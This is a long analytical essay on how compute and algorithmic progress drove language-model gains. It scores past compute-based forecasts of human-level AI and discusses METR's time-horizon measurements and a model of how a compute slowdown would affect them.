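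| Total | About 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations would have given a total gain of only about 20-fold. Moore's law at its revised pace gives a 32-fold gain in ten years. For someone who trained only very small models, algorithms may therefore have improved more slowly than hardware.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

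The experiments used very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. At the 40 tokens per parameter that Gundlach and colleagues used, training the largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 depends on extending the LSTM curve to over 100,000 times more compute. At a loss of 5.3, a model gives the correct next token an average probability (a geometric mean) of 0.5%, far too low for useful text.

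Small errors in an exponent become large when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by up to 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every version, so the finding that a few changes dominated is much more secure than the total of 3,360.

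The experiment may also understate how well LSTMs can scale. Researchers spent years learning how to train transformers at scale, and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the size of the updates for both kinds of network, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings could improve the LSTM's exponent. Among earlier studies, one on speech also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, while others found almost the same exponents for different designs.

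The estimate for mixture of experts could instead be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treated its gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These results differ a lot, but if either is roughly right, scale-dependent changes account for more than 88% of the progress.

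### What better algorithms did for compute

These results support Brooks's point that human ideas were indispensable. A laboratory still using the LSTM in 2023 would have needed 352 times the compute to keep up. It would have been four years behind even if its compute grew 4.3-fold a year, and almost nineteen years behind if its budget stayed constant.

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule also support Sutton's view of which ideas matter. They contain no grammar and no facts about the world, and they offer only a modest advantage on 2012-era computers. They became valuable because compute kept growing. Dividing progress into a part due to compute and a part due to algorithms is therefore misleading, because each part depended on the other.

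For premise 5, this means that algorithms did not become a hard limit on language models. The LSTM's loss kept falling with more compute in these experiments, though more slowly. But how quickly learning methods improve, and so when they overtake a hand-built system, depends heavily on whether someone finds a better method.

Small experiments are a poor way to find such methods. A researcher limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen the transformer as a several-fold improvement rather than a several-hundred-fold one, and might have rejected a method that does badly at small scale but well at large scale. The opposite mistake is also possible. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. More compute therefore helps researchers discover algorithms as well as use them.

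However, researchers may have found algorithms that need a lot of compute because they expected to have it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests this explanation and argues that if compute were limited for a long time, researchers might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The history of a period in which compute grew a millionfold cannot rule this out. This possibility affects whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips.

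### The rate depends on the starting point

Scale-dependent algorithms also make it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving, because the result depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a laboratory that trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year and changes nothing else. Compared with an LSTM, its compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63% a year, or more than elevenfold in five years. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at 2, so the rate of progress is zero. Both figures are correct, because the laboratory benefits more each year from having given up the LSTM but has not found any new algorithms.

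A statement such as "algorithms improve threefold a year" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the older method and the scale of the comparison. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a given performance to halve, all between six and eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another comes from the study by Ho and colleagues, which assumed that scale makes no difference.

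Newer estimates use scores on tests of ability instead of loss, and many are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a gain of about fivefold a year (interval 2 to 10) when it bases the effect of compute on Meta's first LLaMA models, and fourfold (1 to 10) when it uses LLaMA 2. It assumes that progress is the same at every scale because there was too little data to test this. Across the studies that Ho reviewed for Epoch AI, the error bars span 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. But tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and he thinks their designs do not look different enough to explain that.

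### Better text or better networks

Part of the explanation may be that developers improved the training text more than the networks. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, but noted that changes to network design had recently started to matter more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better training text and better model recipes between 2019 and 2025. They used published recipes, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo-2, and public collections of text, from pages that Reddit users had recommended to a heavily filtered crawl of the web. They trained models with these recipes on the different collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better text gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7.

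Multiplying the two gains gives a 44-fold improvement, but the newest recipe and text together improved efficiency by only 57% a year, or about 15-fold in six years. As in the ablations, the separate gains overstate the combined one. The experiment also favours text over recipes in at least two ways. Filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for bad text. And much of the work on recipes was meant to keep training stable or within a computer's memory in far larger runs, so the experiment could not measure its benefit. Patel and Han therefore think that the newer recipes mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, which agrees with the results on scale-dependent algorithms.

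People still improve the training text, though much of this work now also relies on machine learning. To build the best filters, developers train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, instead of writing rules about what makes a good page.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has worked at Google and Cohere, doubts that scale deserves so much of the credit. Hooker (2024) asks in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* whether bigger is always better. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports two examples from her later paper on the subject. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters.

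The leading models stopped growing for a while. Erdil (2024) noted in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that parameter counts had risen from 117 million in GPT-1 to about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4, but that the frontier models of late 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers trained a model 22 times larger on 3.5 trillion. By the formula 6ND (six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens), training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, a fivefold difference. That is still a real gain in efficiency, and other comparisons confirm it. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam after training with about the same compute.

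Some small models also get part of their ability from a larger one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares the smallest models that reached a fixed, low test score. Google's Flan UL2 reached it with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with about 2.5 × 10²¹, about 50 times less, but that figure covers only the last stage of its training. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what remained to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. The original had been trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times as much as Flan UL2.

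The same study finds that between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best MMLU score rose by 54 percentage points, or 2.5 on a log-odds scale. Technical progress shared across the industry accounts for 0.7 of that 2.5, and the rest came from scale, the methods of individual companies and differences between particular models. Small models can overtake the large models of a few years earlier, but developers can use most of the same improvements in new large models.

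### The hardware lottery

Compute-equivalent gain counts every FLOP equally, but chips do some calculations much faster than others. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Unsuitable hardware and software held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had worked out the main ingredients of deep convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at the large parallel calculations these networks need. The popular programming languages in AI, LISP and Prolog, were suited to symbolic methods. The prospects for neural networks improved when researchers began to use graphics chips. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did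 similar work with a handful of graphics chips.

Current hardware favours methods that consist mostly of multiplying matrices. Computer Architecture Today, a blog by specialists in chip design, describes today's chips as exceptionally good at this and any idea that needs something else as risky and unlikely to succeed. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which try to represent how the parts of an object fit together but rely on operations that graphics chips perform slowly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that if manufacturers tune their chips to transformers, text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another, could lose out even if it would be better in the long run.

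Brooks had expected special-purpose chips to be tied to one kind of network, so that each new problem would need new hardware. Developers mostly avoided this by using transformers for almost everything. But this makes a rival design harder to try, because it would have to compete with years of work tuning transformers while running on chips that weren't designed for it.

The hardware lottery helps explain why transformers replaced LSTMs so quickly. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps thousands of arithmetic units busy, whereas an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. The lottery does not explain the difference Gundlach and colleagues measured, because they counted FLOP rather than hours, and an LSTM doesn't use more FLOP because it runs slowly on a graphics chip. Hardware could still have affected their result indirectly, since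 researchers had less reason to improve a network that ran slowly.

Sutton argues that methods that can use growing computation will win, but the hardware lottery means that a method's success is evidence about both the method and the chips it ran on. The computation that became cheap after the mid-2000s was mostly parallel arithmetic, so a method that needed long chains of dependent steps gained much less, however general it was. But poor hardware does not explain why hand-built rule bases stalled in the 1980s, because symbolic AI then had suitable languages and even computers built to run LISP.

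## Past forecasts made from computing power

Since the 1970s, people have used the growth of computing power to predict when machines will match human intelligence. They usually estimate how much calculation the human brain does, then extend the trend in hardware prices to find the year in which a computer of a chosen price will do as much. The early forecasters made little allowance for better algorithms because they assumed that good programs would follow once researchers had fast enough machines.

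A forecast based on computing power can be right about the hardware and wrong about when a capability would arrive, or the reverse. Some forecasters also predicted which methods would benefit, and those predictions deserve a separate score.

### Moravec in 1976

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared the brain with the PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories at the time. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second:

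40 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 4 × 10¹³ bits per second

By the same measure a PDP-10 managed roughly 10⁷, so the brain was a few million times as powerful, which he rounded to a million. In 1976 about $1,000 in parts bought a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10, and a million dollars bought a thousand of them. Moravec expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years as microprocessors found mass markets, and tenfold in the five years after that:

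1,000 machines × 100 × 10 = 1 million machines

Moravec forecast that a million dollars would buy the computing power of a human brain by 1986. By his own later figures, computing still cost $1,000 per million instructions per second (MIPS) in 1990. One MIPS is about the speed of a PDP-10, so a million dollars bought the equivalent of a thousand PDP-10s, a thousandth of what he had forecast for 1986. The comparison is rough, since his 1976 price was for parts bought in bulk and the 1990 price was for a finished computer.

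Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times as powerful. He also pointed out that a slow machine can do the same work as a fast one given more time. By Moravec's estimates, a PDP-10 needed about 160,000 seconds, or almost two days, to process one picture fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he lacked only speed, he should have been able to demonstrate a solution on a single picture.

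This was a good argument, and later progress did need new ideas, such as the transformer. But McCarthy also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough, and nothing since has supported that. At a million operations a second, a PDP-10 would take about 30 trillion years to do the calculations used to train GPT-6 Astra.

### The retina and the $1,000 computer

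In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, whose function was well understood. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that this gave 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain, which he predicted a $10,000 computer would reach by about 2020 or 2030.

The best-known version is Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

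1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected home computers to reach this speed before 2030, and he thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

The date depends on which trend he extended. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, and reaching 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings. That gives 2016 if capacity doubles every 12 months, 2024 if it doubles every 18 months and 2033 if it doubles every two years.

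This forecast did well on hardware. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale for $999 in early 2025, performs about 56 trillion operations per second at 32 bits and more than 100 trillion at 16 bits. However, Moravec had a general-purpose computer in mind, and an ordinary processor at that price is far slower.

He was also right about which methods would benefit from faster computers. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best vision programs were hand-crafted, but at 100 MIPS a program had so many parameters that learning could set them better than "overburdened programmers". Similarly, programs that read printed text in the late 1980s used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, until faster computers made trainable ones practical. He expected companies to train robots' programs on large central computers and copy the results into many cheaper machines, much as developers now do with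 language models.

Moravec's check on his estimate of the brain's computing power has not held up. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the near-even match as support. But a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC that examined about 6,000 positions a second. At Moravec's rate of 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 96 MIPS, or a millionth of his figure for the brain. Better software reduced the computing power needed to match Kasparov by a factor of about 30,000.

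In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines with this much power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, a later date than he gave for the hardware. That forecast is not yet due. He had predicted that machines would master theorem proving early, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. Mathematics and robotics have followed that order so far, but fluent conversation came sooner than he suggested.

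### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but he counted connections between neurons:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶

This is 200 times Moravec's figure, but Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2019 because he thought the growth of computing would keep accelerating. The 2025 graphics card is still roughly 100 times too slow at 16 bits, and closing that gap at 37% growth a year would take almost 15 more years.

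Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks much better. In this test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that the prediction would come true. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations. The bet requires interviews of about two hours each, so it is still open. Kurzweil was only partly right about the method. He expected neural networks to matter, but also expected much of the software to come from scanning and copying the brain, which played no direct part in building language models.

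Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, published a forecast on his blog of when human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad abilities of a person, would arrive. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged. It was a probability distribution in which the most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, with a long tail of later dates. He also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. Whether any system qualified by then depends on how the term is defined. GPT-3 appeared five months after that date.

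Legg has said that his view came from Kurzweil's book, which he read around 2001. He concluded that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially, which would make scalable learning algorithms more valuable and encourage people to invent them. This is close to Sutton's thesis, and DeepMind's results in Go supported it. As of December 2026, Legg's predicted date has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. AI agents can write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but no system can do everything an ordinary person can.

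### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this kind. It was about transformative AI, which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

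Moravec and Kurzweil had asked what it would take to run a mind. Cotra asked what it would take to train one with the algorithms of 2020. Epoch AI summarises her six answers, called biological anchors, and the weight she gave each:

| Anchor | What training would have to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's calculations from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
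| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the calculation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

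The remaining 10% of the probability covered the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before it is possible to tell whether a change has helped. If each training sample requires a day of experience instead of a second, training on the same number of samples takes far more compute. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

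Next she estimated how much compute the largest project could afford each year. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then grow more slowly, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years. She then compared affordable compute with the spread of requirements and got a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

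Two years after her original forecast, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed surprisingly fast, but the most important reason was that she now thought a less capable AI could be transformative, a change that new data on chips could not have produced. An AI that automated most AI research might be enough, because if it sped up the field tenfold, ten years of remaining work would take one.

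### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong

Her forecast of raw compute was very good. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so a billion-dollar training run would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending her trends to September 2026 gives about 10²⁷ FLOP, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released that month, is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The match may not last, because growth slows after 2025 in her model.

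Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written by the blogger Scott Alexander in early 2026, attributes the forecast's error to its assumption about algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Alexander uses an estimate of threefold a year. Over six years, these rates produce gains of about 5 times and 730 times. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which implied that the compute required for a given level of performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task nobody has yet achieved. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

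The threefold rate is uncertain. It matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues, but Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain they could explain to the transformer, which predates Cotra's report. Improvements after the transformer amounted to about a tenfold gain by 2023. That is still faster progress than Cotra assumed, but it excludes later gains from reinforcement learning, so the size of her error remains unclear.

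The forecast date depends heavily on the growth rate. The medium-horizon anchor is about 10¹¹ times the compute used for GPT-3. If effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gains from algorithms) grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate Alexander attributes to Cotra, reaching the anchor takes 20 years. At 10.7-fold a year, his figure for the actual rate, it takes less than 11, which points to 2031. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 re-run of a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, likewise moved its date from about 2040 to 2030. Both corrections use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

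*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Neither side can be sure yet, because nobody has trained a transformative model. If algorithms did improve threefold a year, GPT-6 Astra's training was equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, which is well above the lifetime anchor's median and a little over two orders of magnitude below the next anchor's.

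Critics identified some of the weaknesses at the time. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed how little evidence supported the figure for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values instead of ranges for price trends and algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. That hasn't happened, though he was right to expect an earlier date.

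Cotra's more recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her January 2026 forecasts of that year's progress in software engineering already felt much too conservative.

### Why spending was hard to foresee

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, put their median answers into Cotra's model:

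| Input or result | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending to double after that | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for the compute required to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |

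The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, although their question was about image recognition. Their spending forecast proved too low almost immediately. The upper end of their range for 2024 was $70 million, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the model had cost more than $100 million.

Moravec first overestimated and later underestimated how much would be spent on computers for AI. In the mid-1970s he imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme that would supply a trillion operations per second within ten years. Instead, AI laboratories bought cheaper computers as prices fell. He later calculated that the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful. By 1998 he had concluded that nobody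 would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one human when millions of people were available. He expected companies to copy what one large computer had learned into many robots, which would spread the cost of training, but he still thought AI research would have to wait until that much computing power became cheaper.

The price of computation reflects the work of many companies over decades and changes fairly smoothly, but AI budgets depend on a few companies' judgement of what the next model will earn, which depends on how well the last one worked. Forecasting spending therefore requires first forecasting capability, which the spending forecast was supposed to help predict.

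### Forecasts that growth would stall

People who predicted a slowdown have a mixed record too. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers warned that chips were near their limits, because the details on them were becoming almost as small as the wavelength of the light used to make them. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths and progress sped up. In 1996 writers in newspapers and scientific magazines worried that progress in electronics might last only another decade. They were partly right, since the clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Moravec had expected devices based on quantum interference to take over, but manufacturers kept the transistor and built parallel chips.

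In *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021), a panel for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence declared Moore's law over and cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Even if Moore's law continued, the panel wrote, "such an accelerated rate of growth in model size is unsupportable".

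That rate is almost elevenfold a year, and growth at that pace did end. It would have multiplied compute more than three million times between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, while the actual increase was about 3,000-fold. Epoch AI reports evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published it. Taken literally, the remark about model size also held up reasonably well, because the leading models of late 2024 had roughly as many parameters as GPT-3. But the panel treated size and training compute as the same thing, and compute kept growing about 3.5-fold a year, far faster than Moore's law.

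The panel concluded that deep learning's dominance "may be coming to an end", which was wrong, at least for the five years since. The panel also thought that the most progress over the next decade might come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit reasoning. That forecast runs until 2031. The success of language models paired with proof checkers supports it in mathematics, but most of the advance in language and programming came from larger training runs and better ways of training neural networks.

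In 2022, Thompson and colleagues gave an economic reason to expect a slowdown. Across chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, steady improvements had required exponential increases in computing power. If chips stopped getting cheaper, each tenfold increase would cost ten times as much, and they expected buyers to find this "economically unappetizing".

The arithmetic is sound, but the warning is conditional, and price-performance has kept rising. AI companies have also been willing to pay more than the warning assumed, and have increased their training compute mostly by spending more. The five fields in the study had no product that could attract spending on that scale. The warning could still prove right for AI if revenue stops growing.

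### The scores

| Forecast | Hardware | Method that would benefit | Date of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | About a thousandfold too optimistic | Raw power first, refinement later: partly right | Brain-equivalent power by 1986, with no separate date for the capability |
| Moravec, 1998 | About right, for graphics chips | Learning: right | About 2050: not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | About a hundredfold too optimistic | Neural networks and brain scans: half right | Turing test by 2029: open, looks good |
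| Legg, 2011 | No separate figure | Scalable learning: right | Mean of 2028: open |
| Cotra, 2020 | Close so far | Large neural networks: right | Median of 2050: open, probably late |
| AI100, 2021 | Right about OpenAI's rate, wrong about a stall | End of deep learning's dominance: wrong so far | None |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 | Condition not met | None | Slower progress: not seen in AI so far |

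Kurzweil's forecast shows that hardware and capability are only loosely connected. If human-level conversation had required a $1,000 machine with 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, it would still be more than a decade away. He overestimated both how quickly chips would improve and how much computing conversation needs, and the two errors may have offset each other.

Estimates based on the brain vary so widely because biology does not determine what counts as an operation or how much of the past counts as training. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second assumes efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons, and he doubted that this would be enough to simulate the neurons individually. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on his figure a brain does 10²³ operations by that age. GPT-3 was trained with three times as many and was far below human level. Counting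 evolution as well brings the total to around 10⁴¹. Cotra's lowest and highest medians differ by 13 orders of magnitude, or 23 years of growth at 3.6-fold a year.

These seven rows amount to far fewer than seven independent tests. Two are by Moravec, and Legg took his premises from Kurzweil. All seven concern the same stretch of history, in which one boom in spending decided much of the outcome. If investors had lost interest in neural networks in 2015, Cotra's estimate for 2025 would have been much too high, and the AI100 panel would look far-sighted. The selection is not random either. Legg's blog post is famous because its date now seems reasonable, and nobody has counted the forgotten forecasts from the same years.

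## Forecasting when the growth of computing power changes

Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra tried to forecast human-level or transformative AI directly from computing power. A forecaster can now make a narrower prediction about how difficult a task AI agents will be able to complete, and how much longer progress will take if compute grows more slowly. METR measures this difficulty regularly, so its results can prove such a forecast wrong within a year or two.

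### METR's time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, counted in the time a human expert needs for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, of which there are over a hundred, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to its results:

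P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours, since 1/(1 + 2/8) = 0.8.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent with this horizon may not be able to do an employee's work for a day, because the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, a program can score them, and the human testers knew no more about each project than a new hire would.

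From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Recent growth has been faster. Globaia, an organisation that makes data visualisations, reports that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year, and reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth since 2024 at tenfold a year.

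These figures have become less certain as the models have improved. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR already put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

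In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful.

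### A model that links the horizon to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived what should happen to the time horizon if compute grows more slowly. They start from two equations. In the first, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*, measured as a compute-equivalent gain:

Y = F(A × C)

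The second equation, which economists use for the production of ideas, describes how efficiency improves:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*E* is the compute a laboratory spends on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the algorithms improve.

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ/A^β. Suppose *E* grows at a steady rate. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, efficiency speeds up until it keeps pace, and if E^λ grows more slowly, efficiency slows down. The two end up growing at the same rate, so

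growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment takes only months at the recent pace of compute growth. Now let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute (A × C) rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, then

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

All growth rates here are logarithmic. From 2019 to 2025 both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so the multiplier γ × (1 + λ/β) must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

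γ is estimated at 0.454, and λ/β for OpenAI at about 0.95. With that γ, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. With that λ/β, almost half the effect of a compute slowdown comes from slower algorithmic progress, because a laboratory that can run fewer experiments finds fewer improvements. A forecaster who assumed that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate would leave out that part of the effect.

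GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 73 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month in early 2029, 3.6 years after GPT-5's release. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its exponential growth rate halves (ln 2 is half of ln 4), and the horizon doubles every 14 months. The same 6.2 doublings then take 7.2 years, until late 2032.

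### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model requires γ to be constant, so F must be a power law. If it is, plotting the horizon against compute on log-log axes should give a straight line for each family of models built with the same algorithms, and the lines should all have the same slope.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They mostly inferred the horizons from scores on other tests, but they also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally does. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, giving each combination of family and test its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

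The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a model with the ideal balance of size and text would have needed to reach the same loss. With these adjusted figures, R² rose to 0.949.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it tests only the first equation. Algorithms hardly differ within a family, so the comparison gives no evidence about what makes algorithms improve. The sample is also small, with only two families. A curve that flattens at high compute fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

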